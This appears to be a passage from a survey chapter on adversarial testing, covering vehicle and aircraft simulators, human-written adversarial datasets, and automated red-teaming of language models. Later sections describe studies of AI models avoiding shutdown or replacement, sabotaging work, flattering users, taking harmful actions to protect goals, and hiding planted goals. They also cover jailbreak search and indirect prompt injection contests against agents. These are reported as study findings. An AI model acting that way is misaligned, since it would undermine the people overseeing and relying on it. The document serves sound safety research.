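Researchers have mostly checked that accuracy for ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of their highway traffic and found that speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings. At the human crash rate, that distance would produce an expected 0.04 crashes, too few to test whether dangerous behaviour was equally realistic. They also assumed that all drivers choose manoeuvres independently and finish every lane change within a second.

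*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that dangerous events may occur at the wrong rate in such simulations, and corrects for this using studies of what causes real crashes. If simulated drivers cause twice as many rear-end collisions through inattention as real ones do, the developers can halve the frequency of inattention. This assumes that the crash rate is proportional to the frequency of the error that causes the crashes. If a crash happens only when two drivers are inattentive at once, halving the frequency of inattention would cut the crash rate to a quarter. A simulation that reproduces the crashes of human drivers may still misrepresent situations that are easy for people but hard for software.

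The mixed-reality tests in Michigan removed some of these doubts. The car's computers, brakes and tyres were real, so a late reaction or a long braking distance came from the actual vehicle. But the vehicles it had to avoid were simulated, so its sensors never measured them. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about planning and braking than about perception.

The best check would be to run the same scenarios in a simulator and on a track, including ones that the target passed in simulation. Repeating only the simulated crashes on the track would show how many were false alarms, but not how many real failures the simulator had missed, which is the more dangerous error.

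The ACAS X simulator ran the actual software that the developers had supplied, so the instructions it issued were the system's real responses to the simulated inputs, and the developers could trace the reason for them. It was unclear whether pilots and aircraft would ever produce those inputs. In one case, Lee and colleagues could not say how the two aircraft would have reached their starting positions. The simulation also assumed that pilots obeyed every instruction and that sensors had no noise, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction or by a faulty altitude reading, however likely either might be in real flights.

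## Studies in which people write the adversarial data

The ACAS X search could only combine disturbances that its developers had built into the simulator. A person testing a language model can try anything they can think of, such as a pun, a double negative or a fact about geography. People can also serve as the oracle, because usually only a reader can tell whether a model has misinterpreted a sentence.

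In a method called collection with a model in the loop, a person writes an input and immediately sees whether it fooled the target model. Other people check the inputs that fooled the model, and the platform keeps those they confirm. The developers then retrain the model on the collected data, and in the next round people write inputs against the stronger version.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

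*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

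The writers were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each passage, the procedure was as follows:

1. The worker received the passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The model returned its probability for each label.
3. If the model chose the intended label, the worker tried again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
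4. If the model chose a different label, the worker explained what might have misled it, and two other people checked the example. A third person settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded examples that remained in dispute.

Workers earned a bonus for every confirmed failure. The test sets contain only confirmed failures, while the training sets also include hypotheses that the model labelled correctly.

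| Round | Target | Training / test examples | Confirmed error rate | Average tries per passage | RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 / 1,000 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 / 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 100,459 / 1,200 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa were leading language models at the time. The RoBERTa model in the last column scored about 91% on an ordinary test set for the same task, so the workers had found many weaknesses that this test set did not reveal. The error rate rose slightly in the third round because the researchers added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and other sources, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%.

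These error rates are attack success rates, since the workers were trying to fool the model. They also depend heavily on the checking. The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in the first round, but only about half in the later rounds. Riccio and Tonella saw the same pattern with image classifiers. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so the workers' own mistakes make up more of the apparent failures.

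Some of the test examples came from workers whose writing never appeared in the training data. Before training on any adversarial data, RoBERTa scored about the same on these examples (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After training, it scored 49.7% on them and 53.7% overall. This 4-point gap suggests that the model had partly learned the habits of individual writers, though Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible.

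The kinds of failure also changed between rounds. Among the failures that an expert analysed, 38% in the first round and 32% in the second involved reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates, and the share fell further in the third. The share that required outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. The change in sources probably explains some of this, but retraining may also have repaired some of the weaknesses, leading the workers to move on to others.

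### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public web platform called Dynabench. It started with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Confirmed error rates ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech.

The figure for inference is more than three times the overall rate of 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported, although almost all of the examples came from their dataset. The two papers presumably divided the failures by different totals, for instance one by all attempts and the other by only the stored examples. Such rates are therefore hard to compare even when the data is nearly the same.

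In the sentiment project, some workers invented sentences, while others edited a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In later rounds, the analysts also made minimal changes to about half of their entries to create versions with the opposite correct label. Such pairs help locate the model's decision boundary more precisely.

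Adversarial data is expensive because people have to check it. Creating and validating an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier datasets collected without a model in the loop. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models improved, because people would need more attempts to find each failure, but hoped that the tests would stay useful for longer.

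A year later, *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform so that other researchers could set up benchmarks for their own tasks. The method works best when an input has one correct label. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that it is harder to tell whether a model that writes free text has been fooled. People still attack live models in prize contests. The target is usually a chatbot or an agent, and an attack succeeds when it makes the target break a rule.

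### Pairing a person with a language model

On Dynabench, people had to invent every input. AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, developed at Microsoft, gives most of this work to a language model, in their experiments GPT-3. The user starts with a few tests on a topic, such as neutral statements about immigration that a sentiment classifier shouldn't label negative. The program then repeats these steps:

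1. It puts about seven of the tests into a prompt, usually with the ones closest to failure last, because later examples influence the language model more.
2. The language model writes between 25 and 150 new tests in the same style.
3. The program runs them on the target and sorts them by how badly the target does.
4. The user looks at the top few, accepts the valid ones and groups them into subtopics. The accepted tests can then go into the next prompt.

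The user filters the tests that the language model proposes and rarely writes anything. Filtering is necessary because the model often proposes tests with the wrong expected answer. For example, it suggested that a classifier should not label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative, although the sentence plainly is.

The search can start from tests that the target passes. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier correctly gave a 0% probability of being positive. After three more rounds of suggestions, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated 94% likely to be positive. The failure score guides the search as miss distance does in aircraft simulations, except that a person checks each step.

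Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with ten experts in machine learning or language processing. The experts had eight minutes per task to find failures in a sentiment classifier or a text-completion model. They used either AdaTest or CheckList, a method in which testers work through a list of capabilities and write tests by hand, often from templates. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates.

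Variety seems to explain much of the gain. In an earlier user study of CheckList with 18 participants, *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) found that people who had the list of capabilities but no templates often missed failures because their tests were too similar, even when they tested the right capability. For example, the commercial classifier recognised "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

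In a second study, 24 people without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would classify as toxic. They spent five minutes per topic with an improved version of the Dynabench interface and then ten minutes with AdaTest, and found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since they always used AdaTest second, practice may account for some of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold gain.

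They had also asked the participants to write some statements on behalf of the other political side. When other participants judged whether they might post these statements themselves, they said yes half as often as they did for statements that people had written from their own point of view. A tester who imagines how another group speaks therefore produces many inputs that the group would not write. This is a good reason to recruit testers from the groups that use a system.

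In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), users of AdaTest++, an extended version of AdaTest, wrote more tests themselves in the first half of a session and relied more on prompt templates in the second half. This seems sensible, since the language model needs examples before it can produce useful variations.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues adapted the idea to images in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). The user of their tool, AdaVision, describes a group of images in words, the tool retrieves matches from a very large public collection, and the user labels them. Retrieving existing images avoids some of the validity problems of image generators, but the tool can only find situations already in the collection.

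### Prize contests and outside experts

In September 2024, the company Gray Swan opened the Arena, a website where people compete for money by trying to make AI models break their rules. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the company relaunched the site in October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

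The contest is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will read while doing another task. The agents run in simulated environments. Gray Swan tests these environments for escape routes beforehand and monitors them during the attacks. A human has to direct every agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour.

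In the first contest, participants could break some models within minutes, most often open models from Chinese developers. Models from companies that had invested more in safeguards, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, took many hours to break but usually failed within about a day. These figures come from Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, which sells such tests to model developers. They are plausible, but the time until a model first fails is only a rough measure of robustness because it also depends on the number and skill of the attackers.

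The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by membership of its chat server rather than by who submitted attacks. Neither this count nor the prize money shows how many attempts a successful attack took. Calculating an attack success rate would require the number of attempts per model and the rule for judging them.

The people who enter contests also change over time. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to carry them out. The new site therefore offers beginners' challenges and training certificates.

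Public contests use models with their safeguards switched on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants in the private contests are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements, which reduces the risk that a working attack spreads but gives outsiders less opportunity to check the results.

Microsoft pays for outside expertise without running a contest. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced the company's External Red Team Alliance in July. The alliance includes 18 university research groups, according to Pistorius (2026). The University of Washington received $25,000 for its group, and NYU (2026) reports a gift of the same size. The gifts are unrestricted, so they fund independent research rather than pay for each failure found.

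Microsoft explains the programme by arguing that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist knowledge, other languages or regional understanding that no internal team can fully supply. AdaTest's political study supports this argument, although it tested short statements about American politics and not the security failures that also concern Microsoft.

### Data selected against one model

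The NYU group's leader, Sam Bowman, had earlier co-written two papers criticizing adversarial test sets. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a test set made of one model's failures no longer represents the task, because it leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if the task requires it. A new model could be worse at those things without scoring lower.

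Such a test also favors models whose errors differ from those of the model used to build it. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and they both miss only 20 of the same questions. Both are 90% accurate. On a test consisting of the first model's 100 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the second model was much better.

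Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the size of this effect, mostly using a filter called AFLite. The filter trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using a model's internal representation of each example as input. It removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The researchers applied the filter to four existing datasets with each of 18 models as the adversary, the model that determines which examples remain.

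The filtered tests were harder for nearly all models. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking changed with the adversary. Except for the weakest models, which could not fall further, almost every model dropped several places when it was the adversary, and none rose.

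Noise probably causes part of this instability. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can change their ranking. The filter also favoured examples on which the original human labellers had disagreed, and stronger adversaries made this worse. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled.

People working with a model in the loop write new examples, rather than selecting existing ones as a filter does. The evidence for this method is more limited than for filtering. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the models that Phang and colleagues trained on ordinary data performed at chance, while RoBERTa, the adversary in those rounds, scored markedly below chance. Nie and colleagues had found that XLNet, another language model, did better than RoBERTa on these two rounds even after both had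 trained on the new data. In the second round, however, XLNet scored 50.7% and RoBERTa 48.9%, a gap smaller than the margin of error of about three points that each score has with 1,000 test examples.

Kiela and colleagues accept much of the objection and propose several remedies. One is to put several models with different architectures in the loop, so that the data depends less on the quirks of any one model. Nie and colleagues had already used several models per round, but these were copies of RoBERTa trained from different random starting points, and they presumably shared most of their weaknesses. Dynabench's next round used two different architectures. Phang and colleagues point out that combining adversaries takes more resources and would not resolve disputed labels. Another remedy Kiela and colleagues propose is to keep the tests from all earlier rounds and combine them with ordinary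 test data.

Failures found in one model can help testers examine another. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran tests written for Microsoft's sentiment classifier on Google's, and most topics revealed failures immediately. The immigration tests did not, but using them as seeds for one round of new suggestions produced some failures.

The objection matters most when someone uses adversarial data to compare models. A developer who wants to repair a particular system needs examples of that system's failures, even if another model would fail on different inputs. For comparisons, Bowman and Dahl suggest adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. A contest like the Arena could provide such a comparison if equally skilled attackers gave every model similar attention.

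### People, programs and pairs

People find failures more slowly than automatic generators do. In Adversarial NLI, workers took a median of about two and a half minutes per confirmed failure, whereas DeepXplore took about a second per failing image. But DeepXplore only altered existing images, while the workers wrote new sentences whose labels other people confirmed.

AdaTest provides a fairer comparison because the same people worked with and without a language model. In a further test, a bilingual user looked for errors in a commercial translation system, such as using the masculine form of a profession for a female subject. The user found 4 errors alone and 32 with AdaTest. The sentences the user wrote alone combined 15 subjects and 11 predicates, nearly all about relatives and their jobs, while the errors found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The test had only one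 user, but the difference in variety is large and fits the results of the controlled studies.

Some evidence also suggests that the pairing finds failures that other methods miss. One company's team had used CheckList and training examples written by GPT-3 to test a model that detects tasks in emails. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many unknown failures, including some on topics they had never considered and others they believed they had fixed. Another team's model for matching text to videos had passed several external red-teaming reviews, but a short AdaTest session revealed new gender bias. Neither case had a control group, so a further hour with the old methods might also have found new failures.

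Ribeiro and Lundberg's user studies show how much a language model adds to a person's work, but not how much a person adds to the model's, because they had no condition in which the model worked alone. Measuring the person's contribution would require running the model without a user for the same length of time, then asking people to remove invalid and duplicate tests from both sets of results. The comparison would have to include the time spent on this checking, since an automatic generator can easily produce more apparent failures than anyone has time to read.

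## Experiments in which language models test language models

In AdaTest, people checked the tests that GPT-3 proposed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar search without people. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. The generator and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. The classifier was a much smaller version, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. Newer platforms still combine a generator, a target and a judge in this way.

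### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of writing questions:

- In zero-shot generation, the generator continued a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone". The researchers repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions.
- In few-shot generation, the prompt also contained five of these questions as examples. If *r* is the classifier's probability that the answer to a question was offensive, the chance of choosing that question was proportional to *e*¹⁰ʳ. A question with *r* = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with *r* = 0.1.
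- In supervised learning, the researchers trained the generator on the zero-shot questions that had led to offensive answers.
- In reinforcement learning, they trained this generator further, with a reward of −log(1 − *r*) for each question. The reward is about 0.1 when *r* is 0.1 and 2.3 when *r* is 0.9.

The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of the zero-shot questions (3.7%). Few-shot generation and supervised learning raised the rate, and reinforcement learning raised it to more than 40% in one setting. But most of the questions in that setting were of one kind, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

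These percentages are attack success rates, though the zero-shot figure comes closest to ordinary sampling, because the generator had no information about the chatbot.

The generators also found different failures than people had. Of the opening questions that paid testers wrote for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. An offensive answer to a harmless question is arguably more worrying, since a user can encounter it by accident. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's answers most closely linked to an offensive verdict, and 37 of them did not occur in the human dataset. However, that dataset contained only 2,598 opening questions, so its smaller size may explain part of the difference.

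For some failures, simple text matching replaced the classifier. A program found 1,709 answers that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. Another 100,000 questions asked for a phone number, and 3,206 of the answers contained one. Some of these numbers belonged to real people or hospitals, and the chatbot had given them as its own. A text search rarely makes mistakes in finding phone numbers, but someone still has to read the answer to see whether the number is out of place.

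The failures also pointed to repairs. One offensive joke about dyslexic people occurred 546 times in the training data, where developers could delete it.

### Why a trained generator repeats itself

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. If one question earns more than any other, the best strategy is to ask only that question. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the generator's original distribution of questions, *π*₀(*x*). With a penalty of weight *β*, the best distribution has a simple form:

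*π*(*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*R*(*x*)/*β*)

*R*(*x*) is the average reward for question *x*. If two questions are equally likely before training and have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the trained generator produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second with *β* = 0.1, and 22,000 times as often with *β* = 0.01. A strong penalty preserves variety but also keeps the generator close to a model that was not very good at finding failures.

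In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) kept the penalty and added two kinds of bonus to the reward. An entropy bonus, −*λ* log *π*(*x*), is larger for prompts that the generator was less likely to write. Novelty rewards favor prompts that differ from all earlier ones. One compares wording by counting shared word sequences, and the other compares meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

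The reward for new meaning falls with repetition because it subtracts a prompt's similarity to every earlier prompt. If this term has a weight of 0.01 and the generator has already produced the "invisible" question 50 times, each earlier copy has a similarity of 1, so producing it again subtracts 0.5 and reduces a reward of 0.9 to 0.4. A question unlike any earlier one would then have a higher total reward, even if its reward before the subtraction was only 0.5.

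Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model, as the generator. In the first task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review so that the target would continue the review in toxic language. Plain reinforcement learning and the new method produced toxic text about equally often, but the new method's prompts were much more varied. In a second task, with targets that follow instructions, the new method also found more failures, presumably because it kept searching after its first successes. A rival method that rewards variety in the target's answers left the prompts repetitive, because the generator had no reason to write new prompts if old ones produced different answers.

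These rewards are higher for prompts that differ more from earlier ones, regardless of how they differ. A developer who wants to know whether the generator ever produced a short question about chemistry still has to search the results.

### An archive with one cell per combination

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) fixes the categories in advance. Its archive is a grid with one cell for each combination of features, and each cell keeps the most effective prompt found for that combination. In one experiment, the researchers searched for trivia questions that a chat model answers wrongly, using topic, question word and length as the features.

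A small version of such an archive could have two topics, chemistry and music, and two question words, "who" and "when". It starts with one question, "Who discovered radium?", which the target answers correctly.

1. The program picks the empty cell for chemistry and "when". A language model called the mutator rewrites the first question as "When did chemists first isolate radium as a metal?" The target answers 1898, the year of radium's discovery, instead of 1910. The program stores the question.
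2. The program picks music and "when", and starts from the new question. The mutator writes "When did an orchestra first perform Schubert's Unfinished Symphony?" The target answers 1822, the year on the manuscript, instead of 1865. The program stores this question too.
3. The program returns to chemistry and "who". The mutator writes "Who gave oxygen its name?" The target answers Joseph Priestley, one of the element's discoverers, instead of Antoine Lavoisier. A judge compares this result with that of the question about radium's discoverer, which the target had answered correctly, and the new question takes its place.

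The cell for music and "who" is still empty. The program will probably pick it soon, because it is more likely to pick cells with weak entries or none. It also uses each successful question as a starting point for other cells. In the real experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues filled 97% of the cells this way, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch, and their questions were also more effective and more varied.

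Samvelyan and colleagues took the correct answers from Llama 2-chat 70B, a larger model from the same family as the 7B target. If the larger model is wrong, the judge may record a correct answer from the target as a failure. The judge also misses errors when both models make the same mistake, as DeepXplore does when all its networks agree on a wrong label.

An effective prompt can also spread through the archive in nearly identical copies. To prevent this, the program rejects any rewrite that is too similar to its parent, which removed about 24% of rewrites. In the paper's main experiment, a search for prompts that get chat models past their safeguards, removing the filter raised the share of archived prompts that succeeded from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the average overlap in wording between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

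The archives also depended on which model was attacked. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, while those found against Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama. This supports Bowman and Dahl's objection to comparing models on data that testers selected against one of them.

A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell, whereas the original method keeps only the best one. The extra prompts help developers judge whether a failure is isolated.

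Neither version groups failures by cause. In the small example, the three stored questions occupy three cells, but the target made the same kind of mistake each time, confusing two facts about the same thing.

### From single errors to failure modes

ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find such common causes. It uses only questions whose answers can be checked. In most of the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes each question and a reference answer, using web search and a Python interpreter. GPT-5.2 also judges whether the target's answer matches the reference.

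The program searches in two ways. Macro search looks for new topics. It groups the earlier questions by meaning, shows the generator a typical question from each group and prompts it for a different one. Micro search stays on one topic and changes names or details. The generator can also reword a question without changing its meaning, to test whether the target answers consistently.

To divide its budget between the two, the program gives each a score:

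*E*/*n* + *β* √(ln *N* / *n*)

*E* is the number of failures found by that kind of search, *n* is the number of tests it has used, and *N* is the number of tests overall. The first term raises the score of the more productive search, and the second raises the score of the one with fewer tests. Suppose micro search has found 20 failures in 40 tests and macro search 4 in 10, with *β* = 0.5. Micro search scores 0.66 and macro search 0.71, so the next test goes to macro search, despite its lower failure rate. The program then applies the same rule inside the chosen search to decide which earlier question to build on. This is a Monte Carlo tree search like the one Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X, except that each point in the tree is a complete test.

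After the tests, the program sorts the failures into failure modes. A language model describes what was wrong with each answer, and the program computes an embedding of the question and this description together. Two questions on unrelated topics can then have similar embeddings if the target made the same kind of mistake on both. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of failures and treats isolated ones as noise.

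The language model then summarizes each group from a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The pairs keep the summary from becoming too broad. For example, "wrong about dates in chemistry" would be too broad if the target gives the right date for the Curies' discovery of radium but the wrong date for its isolation.

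Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, using questions from five existing benchmarks as seeds. Each model faced 500 generated tests, at a cost of less than $0.10 per test. Between 31% and 90% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. For four models, the researchers also grouped the failures that the benchmarks themselves had revealed:

| Target | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
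|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |

ProbeLLM's groups were more numerous, but they were smaller and more specific, and they did not contain more failures in total. For Llama, both sets contained about 240 grouped failures, and for DeepSeek and Claude, ProbeLLM's set contained fewer.

The researchers also compared ProbeLLM with two older methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target. ProbeLLM's questions produced errors 71% to 90% of the time, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR. ProbeLLM left 37% of failures ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with PAIR is of limited value, because its designers built it to make one attack succeed rather than to cover many failures. The version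 they ran also stopped working on a question as soon as the target answered it well, when finding an error would have required more attempts.

### Wrong reference answers

Human checkers found that 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers were correct. When a reference answer is wrong, a correct response counts as a failure, and so do most wrong responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 36% of the questions derived from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. If 6.4% of those questions had wrong reference answers, up to 18% of its recorded failures could be due to the generator's mistakes. This share grows as the tested models improve, as it did when human workers wrote the questions for Adversarial NLI.

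Results with other generators suggest the same problem. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model. All four targets did worse on Llama's questions. The error rate rose from 31% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 32% to 46% for GPT-5.2 and from 41% to 56% for DeepSeek, but only from 55% to 61% for Ministral 8B, the weakest target. Huang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the method works with any generator. A simpler explanation for the rise is that Llama wrote more wrong reference answers. Wrong reference answers cause correct responses to be marked as errors, which raises the error rate most for strong targets because they give more correct responses.

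The method seems more reliable for tracking a family of models over time with the same procedure. The average error rate of OpenAI's models fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. One of the remaining groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised kind of spectroscopy. Such questions are rare in normal use, so errors on them fit the working definition of an edge case, but few people can check the reference answers.

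### Generators that hold a conversation

A single question cannot reveal a failure that develops over several exchanges. Perez and colleagues ran conversations of up to 16 turns between their generator and chatbot, and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely. Newer generators are designed to elicit a specific behaviour.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains generators that it calls investigator agents. The method in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) starts with a written description of a behaviour, such as making a particular false statement. One investigator model writes a reply that fits the description, and another writes a prompt to make the target produce such a reply. Training starts with examples, then reinforces the more successful prompts. A further step pushes the investigator towards prompts unlike those from earlier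 rounds, for the same reason that Hong and colleagues added novelty rewards. For false statements, the researchers drew 25 samples per description, and a judge counted how many contained the statement.

Some prompts from early in training were of little use for finding edge cases. One was mostly sentence fragments for the target to work into its answer, and no ordinary user would write such a prompt.

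Rare behaviours cause a further difficulty. If a target shows a behaviour once in a million replies, an investigator that samples 100 replies per prompt will almost always receive a reward of zero and learn nothing. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce describes a solution that samples replies from a separate proposal model. A bound of this kind follows from the importance-sampling formula. Let *F*(*y*) be a score above 0 and up to 1 for how well a reply *y* fits the description, *p*(*y*) the probability that the target writes this reply and *q*(*y*) the probability that the proposal model does. Since the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms,

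log *P* ≥ average of [log *F*(*y*) + log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

where *P* is the target's average score and *y* comes from the proposal model. The investigator can now earn a reward before the target has shown the behaviour even once. If a change to the prompt makes the target ten times as likely to write each of these replies, the right-hand side rises by 2.3, even if the behaviour is still far too rare to appear in 100 samples.

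Transluce calls this measure the propensity bound. According to the lab's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, it used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Open weights help because the calculation needs the probability that the target model assigns to a given text. Because the measure is a lower bound, it can show that a behaviour occurs at least a certain share of the time after a given prompt, but a low value doesn't show that the behaviour is rare. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 behavioural patterns that Transluce's automated methods elicited from language models.

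### Simulated users and tools

Anthropic has released two open-source programs for testing longer interactions. With Petri, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target model calls, and continues for many turns. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for a list of undesirable behaviours. Bloom starts from a single behaviour, generates many scenarios that might elicit it, and measures how often it appears. Petri is therefore better suited to exploring, and Bloom to comparing models on a known problem.

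Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models from several developers for four behaviours: delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's false beliefs), long-running sabotage when instructed, actions to avoid being shut down or replaced, and bias in the model's own favour. The judge scored each conversation for the presence of the behaviour, and the elicitation rate is the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic reports that designing and running all four tests took only a few days.

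In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with agents from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, to look for harmful behaviour under controlled conditions. Such tests can show that an agent is capable of deceiving or threatening someone in a given situation. They provide little evidence of how common the behaviour is, because the researchers chose the situations.

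A language model can simulate almost any scenario by inventing the tool results, but those results may contradict each other. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) instead uses a simulator with fixed rules. The target model works through an office mailbox and can send messages, publish notices or change settings. A harmful action takes effect only if the target supplies details that appear in the messages, so the action can't succeed by accident. The target can also choose a harmless action, which serves as a control.

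The paper varies how much help the target gets. In the easiest version, a note describes the harmful action. The next version removes the note but shows the target the same facts, and in the hardest, the target has to open the messages to find them. If a target acts harmfully only when the note is there, the note may have prompted the action, but if it does so in all three versions, it found the opportunity on its own. The targets sometimes attempted a harmful action early on and then refused to continue, so a result can depend on whether the tester counts the attempt or the final decision.

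### Searching for failures that someone planted

Researchers seldom know how many failures a search has missed. With language models, they can find out by training a model to have a particular flaw and then having a generator look for it. The searches on ACAS X and the runway detector had no such known answer to check against.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports such a test by Anthropic researchers. The target had a hidden goal, and an investigator agent was told that there was something to find. The agent could talk to the target, analyse data and examine the target's internal activations. In one example, it hypothesised that a target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. In realistic conditions, single runs found the hidden goal only 13% of the time, often because the agent settled on an early hypothesis and didn't consider others.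 Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It did best with black-box tools that had a second language model write many different prompts and returned all the replies. One of the black-box tools has the target write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal something it would hide in its own replies. White-box tools helped less, but the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of them.

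Researchers train a planted behaviour into a model on purpose. It may be easier to find than a natural failure, since the training examples all reinforce it, or harder, if the researchers also trained the model to deny it. Detection rates for planted behaviours are best used to compare search methods, because a developer can't use them to estimate what share of a real model's failures a method will find.

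### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these experiments use a language model or classifier as the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues compared judges with people on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. People agreed with each other on 83% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on 81%, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 78%. With only 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the judges may be as good as a second person or noticeably worse.

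High agreement can also be misleading when most replies belong to one class. If 80% are failures, a judge that calls every reply a failure is right 80% of the time. In a cybersecurity experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues, the automatic evaluation counted all archived prompts as successful on all four targets. Human experts confirmed 94% for one target, 92% for another and 80% for the other two.

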